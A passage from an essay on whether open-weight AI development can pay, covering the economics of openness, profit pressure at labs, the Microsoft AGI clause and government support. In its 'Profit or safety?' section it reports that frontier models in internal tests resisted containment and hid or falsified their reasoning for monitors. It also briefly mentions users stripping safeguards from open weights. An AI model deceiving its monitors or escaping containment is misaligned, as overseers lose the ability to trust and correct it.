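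Bostrom gives a more favourable answer for a single laboratory, but he assumes that the money it gives up would not have gone into research. That may be true of a rich donor, but Zhipu would probably put any extra income towards its next model.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper contains a small model that can show both effects. Suppose AGI requires k ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. If n researchers share everything, the chance that they have all the ideas within y years is

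(1 − e^(−rny))^k

Bostrom uses this formula to compare a large group with one person. The table applies it to closed and open development, using invented figures. It assumes five ideas, five years, and a rate of 0.02, which means that a researcher discovers each idea once every 50 years of work on average.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone has all five ideas |
|---|---|
| Two closed laboratories with five researchers each | 1.9% |
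| Ten researchers who share everything | 10.1% |
| Eight researchers who share everything | 5.1% |
| Six researchers who share everything | 1.9% |

In the model, sharing makes success about five times as likely if it does not affect funding. If the lost income would have paid for four of the ten researchers, the advantage disappears. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it assumes that ideas are the only thing in short supply. If AGI also depends on very large training runs, sharing ideas would help less and losing income would do more damage.

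### Why companies publish work that helps their rivals

Companies have selfish reasons to publish. Bostrom thinks recruitment is a strong one, because researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers that let them present their work. Ilya Sutskever gave the same reason in his January 2016 email about OpenAI becoming less open, where he called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term (quoted in Willison, 2024).

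A company that does original research also keeps its staff skilled enough to understand and use other people's work. Copying takes time, so the company may have an idea to itself for a while even after publishing it. It can also profit from knowing before anyone else that a technology works, or from selling a product that complements it.

Some of these reasons apply better to papers than to weights. A competitor needs skilled people and several months to turn a paper into a product, whereas seven hosts were selling Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. Publishing papers may also be enough to attract researchers, even if the company keeps its models closed.

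A company can stop publishing when these benefits no longer outweigh the drawbacks. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, argues in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that this is happening. He says that the code and data used to build models matter most for understanding them and are disappearing fastest. He thinks that closing the field is especially harmful while its methods are still unsettled.

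Siegel gives examples and arguments but no count of papers or releases. Some companies have certainly become less open. In 2017 Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. But one famous case does not show how much less the industry publishes, or how much of what it withholds would have helped others.

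### What people have built on open models

The most visible evidence of reuse comes from Hugging Face, whose August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. People had been adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba's own count, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, was over 300,000.

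A derivative can be a model that someone has retrained for medical questions, or just the same model in another file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. That equals 19 per cent of the August total. These conversions are useful, but they do not make a model more capable.

More than 85 per cent of models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 per cent account for nearly all downloads. The number of Qwen derivatives therefore shows that adapting Qwen is cheap and popular, but it is weak evidence of how many adaptations produced new knowledge.

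Companies also build on one another's largest models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Starting from a finished model saves a company the enormous cost of training its own. But many of these releases only compressed a model, converted it or adjusted it for a particular chip, which again spreads existing abilities rather than adding to them.

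### Do scientists use open models?

For the MIT study *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) collected 522,248 scientific papers that cited at least one of 1,629 large pretrained models. They used a language model to read the text around each citation and judge whether the citing researchers had merely mentioned the pretrained model, used it as it was, or customised it with further training. They then corrected for the language model's classification errors.

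Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised open models in 40 per cent of adoptions, compared with 18 per cent for closed models. This is good evidence that access to weights encourages people to alter models. However, use of closed models started from a much smaller base and grew by 423 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 per cent for open models.

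Little of this work was near the frontier. Vision models accounted for 62 per cent of use, and nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. Scientists in every field tended to use models at least three years old. A biologist who adapts an old image model to count cells benefits from openness but does not bring AGI noticeably closer.

The study also misses models that researchers used without citing, and it mainly covers English-language papers that anyone can read for free. It can't show what the scientists would have done without open models. Some would have paid for a closed model or trained a smaller one themselves.

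AI research itself is more relevant to AGI. At the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Llama was the most common model in its sample of papers, 47 per cent of which mainly developed algorithms. Academics evidently rely on open weights for experiments that they cannot run through an API. These counts leave out closed laboratories' unpublished research, which may include their most expensive experiments.

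The lower price of open models also helps researchers. In a software engineering test that 凤凰网 describes, the open GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of the problems at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41. A research group with $10,000 could run about 2,500 such tasks with GLM-5.3 or 750 with Fable 5. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, most open models scored below 10 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent. A scientist limited to open-weight models would currently have a much worse assistant, and this would matter more if AI systems did more of the research themselves.

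### How methods move between open and closed laboratories

Derivatives and downloads may be a poor measure of how openness affects the frontier, because one published idea can matter more than thousands of adapted models. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models. OpenAI adopted it for its GPT models, and both open and closed developers have used it since. Google's search profits had paid for the work, so this example of openness advancing the field also supports Rosa's point about proprietary income.

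Closed laboratories can influence open ones without publishing their methods. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which worked similarly, and a paper describing its training. Other companies, including closed ones, could then study the method. Secrecy seems to have delayed the spread of this technique by months rather than years, partly because competitors could see that it worked.

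Llama shows how research on open weights can contribute to closed models. *Position* (2025), which argues that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from Llama. It reports that developers later adopted several of the resulting methods in closed frontier models.

Llama's release lacks the comparison that a natural experiment needs, although the paper calls it one, because nobody has observed the same field developing while Meta kept Llama closed. If Llama had stayed closed, some of the 60 teams might have used Pythia or another open model instead.

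Closed models have kept improving quickly since OpenAI stopped describing how it trains its models. This does not settle whether the field needs openness, because spending on chips and researchers rose enormously in the same years, and the closed laboratories could draw on a large stock of published research. If they publish less from now on, the effect may take years to appear.

A more informative study would compare research topics that need access to weights with topics that need only an API, before and after a major open release. If the first group grew faster afterwards, openness would be a likely cause. The study would still miss the leading companies' unpublished work. So far, there is strong evidence that open weights spread the use and adaptation of AI, and there are a few good examples of published methods advancing the frontier. There is no reliable estimate of whether those advances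 outweigh the research that lost income would have funded.

### A closer race

Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have little effect on the speed of AI development. He was more concerned that they would narrow the gap between the leading developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems near the frontier.

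The size of a developer's lead matters if making an advanced AI safe takes extra time at the end. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six months to build and test its controls. If it leads by a year, it can stop and do that work, but if it leads by only two months, stopping may let someone less careful overtake it. The same problem arises if the controls make the system worse. A developer far ahead might accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while, but a developer in a close race might not.

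Open models have recently been about four months behind closed ones, so a closed laboratory that paused for six months could expect open models to catch up. Its closed competitors would probably overtake it sooner, as Google overtook GPT-5. While several closed companies are this close to one another, open models add only some of the pressure not to pause. They could become a bigger obstacle if the closed companies agreed to slow down together since, as Bostrom notes, a larger group of competitors is harder to coordinate.

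A closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI. OpenAI originally favored openness partly to prevent such control. If developers could trust one another to share the benefits whoever won, they would have less reason to take risks to be first.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which a project publishes freely at first and closes when its systems become dangerous. The early research would probably have spread by then even if the project hadn't published it, so publishing would do little to make the final race closer. Sutskever's email proposed much the same plan. But a developer that keeps the option of closing has not credibly promised to share AGI, and that promise was much of the reason for wanting openness.

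### Is faster progress a benefit?

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection a few days after OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes a design for a superintelligent AI, Dr. Amoral can run it without waiting for the tests. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon such an AI is run.

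The argument assumes that AI could go from weak to superhuman so quickly that people would have no time to correct mistakes (a "hard takeoff"), and that such an AI would be difficult to control. Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would usefully prevent anyone from gaining too much power, but he thought this benefit was too small to justify a risk of human extinction.

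Hibbard replied in March 2016 that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to already use large computing resources fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden increase in resources or efficiency. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world. A project with such large needs would be hard to hide, so governments could find Dr. Amoral's system and stop it if the public demanded transparency. Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good if the work was secret.

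In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, Alexander says he is now neutral about open weights. He explains that he and other early critics did not yet know how important computing power and scale would be. They had imagined AI as an algorithm, and thought that if it leaked, anyone could run their own frontier laboratory. He says that people who download weights today can use a model but not improve on it.

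That last claim is too strong, since developers often improve open models for particular tasks. But he is right that few of them could train a better general model. Hibbard's prediction about computing power has held up well, though a government won't necessarily stop a project just because it is visible.

Alexander's original worry still partly applies to a developer that publishes its whole recipe, because a careless company with enough chips could follow it. Publishing weights creates a different problem, because users get a finished system without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but he thinks governments would react to the first serious attacks before the damage became catastrophic. He is less confident about biological weapons, because attacks are rare and AI might improve quickly between one attack and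 the next.

### Safety research on open models

Faster progress would be less worrying if safety research sped up as much or more. Bostrom gives reasons to expect either result. Safety researchers already shared much of their work, so general openness might help them less than people trying to make AI more capable. But developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe a model is than about how capable it is, since a weak model soon fails its tests. Outsiders could correct that bias, and they may also care more about the public good than about any one company's success.

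Outside researchers can do more with weights than with an API. They can examine the calculations inside a model, retrain it and test whether its safeguards survive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says some kinds of safety and security research need this deeper access. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, also publishes its training data and copies of its models saved partway through training. Others can use these to reproduce a result or find when a fault appeared during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open weights let more people look for flaws, but those people may not find them.

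The figures for Llama do not show that safety gained more than capability did. *Position* counts 60 safety studies that drew on Llama and about 15,800 citations of the original Llama paper. Some of those citations may be only passing mentions, and 60 is a minimum, but most of the research that drew on Llama was probably about something else. Heavy reuse can also spread mistakes. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same code might all share a flaw in their controls. A fault in a popular Qwen model could now pass into thousands of derivatives.

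He was much more confident that sharing safety techniques is good in almost any circumstances. A closed laboratory can share them without publishing its best model. Outsiders could then test many of the techniques on older or smaller open models, but not the ones meant to correct faults that appear only in the most capable systems.

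## Does the search for profit push labs towards general intelligence or away from it?

Income can pay for research, but earning it may change what researchers work on. A company that depends on customers may keep improving what it can sell this year and never work on the harder problems it would have to solve to build AGI. This would affect open and closed developers, since both need something to sell.

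### The case against profit

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on one of two projects (the figures here are invented). One is a better customer-service program that will bring in $200 million after a year. The other is a new way for AI to learn, with a one in ten chance of bringing in $10 billion after ten years. If investors want a return of 20 per cent a year, the program is worth about $167 million today and the research about $162 million, so the company should choose the program. If they want only 10 per cent, the research is worth about $386 million and the program $182 million. But if competitors copied the discovery and took half the income, the research would be worth about $193 million at 10 per cent, only slightly more than the program.

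Each decision of this kind can be sensible, yet a company that makes hundreds of them may do very little long-term research. Investment also tends to concentrate on one method. Once a method sells, companies hire people who know it and buy chips that suit it. The alternatives then look worse, partly because nobody has paid to improve them. If the favoured method stops improving before it reaches general intelligence, there may be no alternative ready to replace it.

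Goertzel argues that large companies adapt the narrow methods that already make them money, and that these methods will bring diminishing returns. In 2016, Goertzel added that commercial goals would make researchers overlook risks as well as promising ideas.

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it wrote that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It planned instead to license some of its earlier technology, mainly through Microsoft.

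### When the general model became the product

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in 2022, and it became a product that about 800 million people used by early 2026. Its model could write a letter, translate a contract or find a mistake in a program, so OpenAI did not have to build a separate system for each task. Improving the general model improved all these services, and customers paid for the improvement. A company that wanted more sales therefore had a reason to make its model more general.

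The sales helped to pay for larger models, though investors covered much of the cost, especially at OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A company's description of its own product is weak evidence that AGI has arrived. Work that hardly anyone would pay for is better evidence of general ability. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. That version belongs to the same line of models that Anthropic sells, largely to programmers and businesses.

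This refutes the claim that profit must lead to narrow products, but it does not show that the search for profit alone would have led labs to the general method. Google's researchers published the transformer while search advertising paid their salaries, and OpenAI built its first GPT models before it had customers. Sales paid for scaling up a method that had already been discovered.

It also doesn't show that language models were the quickest or cheapest route, because other methods received far less money and nobody knows how well they would have done with more.

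The prediction of diminishing returns is easier to test, and so far the evidence is against it. Ilya Sutskever, who argued for larger experiments at OpenAI in 2017, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He was by then running a company whose appeal to investors depended on new ideas. A year later, Mills' sources described rapid advances in reasoning, science and AI research that had shocked people inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training rewards the attempts that pass a test. Companies had therefore extended their work on language models, not abandoned it. Returns may still diminish later, but commercial labs have found new ways to improve their main product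 when an old one slowed down.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025) reported that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, and described this as putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of ambitious projects such as AGI.

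The list of delayed projects does not fit that description very well. PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google's AI competition* names advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. All of these are products, and advertising would have brought in money fairly soon. OpenAI mostly moved people from several products to its most important one. It had done this before, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used code reds to focus employees on a single goal.

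Stronger evidence of pressure on research came two months later, in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there have to ask senior executives for computing time, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too little to test whether an idea worked. Some projects closed. One former employee described a race among companies to have the best model every quarter.

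Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the company in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data over time without losing what it had already learned. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, and an AGI could hardly do a person's job that way, so this seems a good example of the research that product pressure might crowd out. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for staff and computing power. But Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and considered the existing design more promising. A lab with no customers would also have to turn down some projects, possibly including this one.

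Chen rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that staff had started. He also argued that putting models into use gives researchers faster feedback. Both accounts could be accurate if Chen counted long-term research on language models and the employees were talking only about other research. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question.

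Commercial pressure may also affect what researchers are willing to report. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 after suggesting that his team was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company.

By August 2026 OpenAI was winding down Sora. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the company had fallen behind in both its products and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue without making image or video generators. Calcalist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had so many projects that it moved computing power between teams at the last minute.

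These events support only half of the charge. The market pulled the leading laboratories towards the same kind of general model, and researchers who preferred another approach had to leave or work with fewer resources. But it did not pull the laboratories towards narrow tools, since customers rewarded the company that concentrated on a general model and avoided side products.

The incentive to improve that model could also weaken. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that OpenAI's real advantage was its hundreds of millions of users, who would be slow to leave. If she is right, a company with enough loyal users could earn a good return without the best model, and its owners would have less reason to pay for frontier research.

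### Has industry narrowed AI research?

One company's disputes are weak evidence about the whole field. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) examined AI papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work. It measured how varied the papers' subjects were, how companies compared with universities and public bodies, and how much influence companies had. It used several measures of variety because each treats small or closely related subjects differently.

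For example, if a field's papers are spread evenly over ten subjects, two papers picked at random have a 90 per cent chance of being about different subjects. If 80 per cent of the papers are about one subject and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the chance falls to about 36 per cent.

The variety of AI research grew as deep learning, the use of large neural networks, spread to new problems. It then levelled off and may have begun to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of subjects than universities and public bodies, and focused mainly on those useful to digital businesses, such as language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also did fairly narrow research, while smaller institutions may have helped keep the field varied.

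The study is good evidence that companies concentrate on certain subjects, but not that their money caused the whole field to narrow, since researchers also move to a method because it works. Research on language, one of the companies' favourite subjects, produced the most general AI systems so far, so a narrower range of research did not make AI less general. The data end before ChatGPT's release and exclude work that companies chose not to publish, which is now a much larger part of what they do.

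### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before it. Their business model was supposed to protect research and safety from short-term commercial pressure.

Investors were willing to pay for this. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts about $8 billion raised in three rounds by a company of roughly 50 people. Its most recent reported valuation was $32 billion, in April 2025. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI that June. SSI refused, and Gross left for Meta.

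The largest investment came from Nvidia in July 2026. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion, though neither company confirmed the sum. NVIDIA (2026) said it had seen some of SSI's closely guarded research before investing, and that the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia is an unusually patient investor because it gets part of its money back as sales when a lab spends it on Nvidia's chips.

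By 25 November 2026, SSI had not released a model, product or paper. An investor said in July that SSI would launch a model in August, but it did not. FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 3 per cent, and the chance of none before the end of 2028 at 40 per cent. Sutskever has softened the original plan slightly, saying that even a company aiming straight at superintelligence would release it gradually.

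SSI has raised billions without selling anything, so a laboratory can avoid product pressure. Outsiders cannot tell whether freedom from customers leads to better research, because they have no results to judge. SSI is also more secretive than the companies it wanted to differ from. OpenAI and Anthropic have to show customers what their models can do, while SSI has to satisfy only a few investors, whom it can inform in private.

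SSI's investors will presumably want a return eventually, but the company has put off deciding what to sell until it has a superintelligence, much as OpenAI did in 2019.

### The AGI clause

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let Microsoft profit from the systems OpenAI built before AGI, but under one clause Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

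The two companies therefore had opposite interests in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit the longer the declaration was delayed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much work counts as "most" and who decides when a system outperforms a person at it.

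In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming people at work. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to the same article.

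Profit is easier to check than intelligence, and the profit test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. But profit depends on the market as well as on what a system can do. If competition pushed prices down, a system could do most human work and still not earn $100 billion for its owner. An open model would have been especially unlikely to count as AGI under this contract, because much of the money it made would go to other hosts and to its users.

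Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would no longer end Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models and products, which would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The terms also let OpenAI release open-weight models that met capability criteria, which the announcement did not state.

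Under these terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to a model sooner by never turning it into a product.

Under new terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reached the same conclusion.

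| Terms | How the companies would recognise AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's definition and, reportedly, the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights |
| From October 2025 | A panel of experts would verify OpenAI's declaration | Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, revenue share and rights to research methods |
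| From April 2026 | The announcement gives no test | Nothing in the announced terms |

Just over four months after the last change, OpenAI could announce an "AGI era" without any known effect on what it owed Microsoft. The new terms also removed an odd incentive. Under the old terms, Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but stood to lose much of what it had bought if OpenAI achieved its main goal.

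### Using the best model instead of selling it

So far, better models have led to more sales. This may change when a model can do much of the work of AI research, because its owner may then earn more by using it than by selling access to it.

A lab has to divide its computing power between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a company makes a gross profit of $1 billion a month and expects its next model, due in a year, to add another $1.5 billion a month. It could move half its computing power from customers to running its best model as a researcher, which would reduce gross profit by $500 million a month. If that brought the next model forward by four months, the company would give up $4 billion over eight months and gain $6 billion from the four extra months of sales. If it saved only two months, the company would give up $5 billion to gain $3 billion. With these figures, using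 the model internally is more profitable if it saves more than three months.

Competition strengthens the case. Customers include other AI developers, who could use the model to speed up their own research or train their own models on its outputs. Publishing the weights would give every competitor with enough chips the same automated researcher.

But a company that turned its customers away would still have to pay for its chips, and few investors would fund it indefinitely. A competitor with a model nearly as good could take those customers and spend the income on catching up. The company would also lose the feedback that Chen considers valuable. The most likely arrangement is probably that a company sells its second-best model and keeps the best for itself.

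Anthropic already does something like this. In August 2026 it described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily, along with its Mythos 5 model, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. The company called it one of many exploratory versions it trains as a normal part of research. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 may not have been worth turning into a product.

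### Profit or safety?

In November 2026 Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models. Some wanted to keep the best models inside the companies and offer outsiders products based on them, for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

That is close to what we would expect from the argument from profit, but the staff gave a different reason. Many no longer believed that anyone could release the models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first by releasing the models, so they evidently thought that selling them was still the way to make money.

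Recent decisions mostly support them. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, but the model was out by 3 September. Meanwhile, Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In each case, the company gave safety as its reason for holding back, even though customers gave it a reason to go ahead.

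If a company withholds a model for safety, it should release the model once its safeguards work, and should restrict dangerous models inside the company too. If it withholds the model for profit, it should use the model freely in-house and keep it private even after solving the safety problems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay postponed Anthropic's own use of the model as well as any sales, which fits the safety explanation better. But the account comes from the company, and heavy internal use of Model 2 fits either explanation.

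A company's motive may hardly affect whether it releases its most capable models openly. A company that wants to protect its lead will not publish the weights of an automated researcher, and neither will one that is worried about misuse. If one of today's leading laboratories builds the first AGI, it is therefore likely to be closed, and outsiders might not even be able to rent access to it.

If closed companies kept their best models for internal use, open developers could no longer learn from those models' outputs and would probably fall further behind the true frontier. They would also face weaker competition for customers, because the closed companies would be selling less capable models. Open models could then appear to catch up, and earn more, while the real gap grew.

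An open developer that reached the frontier would face the same temptation. Moonshot publishes its models partly to get the attention of users and investors, and a company with an automated researcher would need that attention much less. Its past openness would be weak evidence that it would keep publishing its models, unless it had made a commitment it could not easily abandon.

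## How do governments change whether open AI can pay?

A university has no sales to protect, so it can keep a promise to publish everything even if its model becomes valuable. But it rarely has enough money to build a frontier model. Governments supply some of the money for open models. As customers, investors and regulators, they also affect what companies can earn from open models.

### Models that don't have to earn anything

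Apertus, Switzerland's national model, is among the most complete public releases. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published its weights, data and training code in September 2025. Mozilla notes that they trained it on public supercomputers. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5.

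A government can easily afford a training run of this size. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the run takes about 4.4 million processor-hours and costs $13 million. Yet Apertus was far less capable than K2.5, which came out less than five months later. Apertus's developers had other aims too, such as covering more than 1,000 languages and leaving out websites that had opted out of AI training. But much of the difference in capability presumably comes from things the $13 million does not include, such as earlier experiments and the staff to run them.

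The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has published its OLMo models on similar terms. Its largest OLMo model at the end of 2025 had 32 billion parameters. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to an open-model project led by the institute, and Nvidia committed $77 million, which also helps its chip business.

The $152 million is meant to last five years. Zhipu spent about twice that on research and development in the first half of 2026. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI was spending fast enough to use up the whole sum in less than four days.

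Grants of this size can pay for models that researchers can study in full, and for work that no company would fund. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These grants cannot pay for a new frontier model every few months. Hibbard expected democratic governments to outspend everyone else on open AI. Some could probably afford to, but none has tried so far.

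### Chinese state support

China's government has encouraged open-source AI since at least 2017. It sees openness as a way to combine the strengths of companies, universities and public bodies, and abroad it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), concludes that this support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models. But it reports that the state has mostly created favourable conditions and has seldom subsidised developers directly. The state educated many of the engineers, paid for academic research and supported the construction of computing centres. A recent policy also encourages universities to count open-source contributions when they assess researchers. Some local governments do fund projects that work with open-source communities.

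Governments are also customers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has reportedly set up models on public bodies' own machines, a service it can charge for.

American politicians say the support is much more direct. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a November report on Chinese models, published with the House select committee on China, that leading developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The two accounts are a year apart, and state support varies between companies. Zhipu has had state investors for years, while DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before it became famous. Even Zhipu raised about 16 times its adjusted loss for the previous half-year in its July 2026 share sale, and ordinary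 investors could buy its shares. State support probably makes losses easier to bear, but private money could have covered them.

China has spent less on AI than the United States. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to about $139 billion, and estimates that the build-out is only 15 to 20 per cent the size of American investment. Most of this money goes on data centres and equipment, which closed models use too.

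Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the support may not last. According to press reports, the government restricted some DeepSeek executives' travel, and its campaign against technology companies from late 2020 showed how quickly its attitude can change. They think a serious accident or a threat to national security might lead it to limit open releases. The House report says that by November 2026 Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. No such restriction seems to be in force, since Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro that month. Chinese companies must also register foreign share sales, including those in Hong Kong, with the national securities regulator, so the government could delay Moonshot's listing, although there is no sign that it has.

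### Why regulators worry about published weights

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it or switch the model off. If the company has published the weights, it can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right "chokepoints".

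Published weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. The House committee says that removing them from Zhipu's latest model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This model particularly worries the committee because of its hacking ability. The committee also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals find open models useful, but it does not show that the attacker would have failed without one.

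A regulator can't recall a model's weights once they are published, but it can stop companies from hosting the model, selling products based on it or paying its developer. Restrictions may therefore reduce the developer's income much more than they reduce access to the model.

### The debate in Washington

The 2026 debate was mainly about Chinese open models, not open weights in general. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

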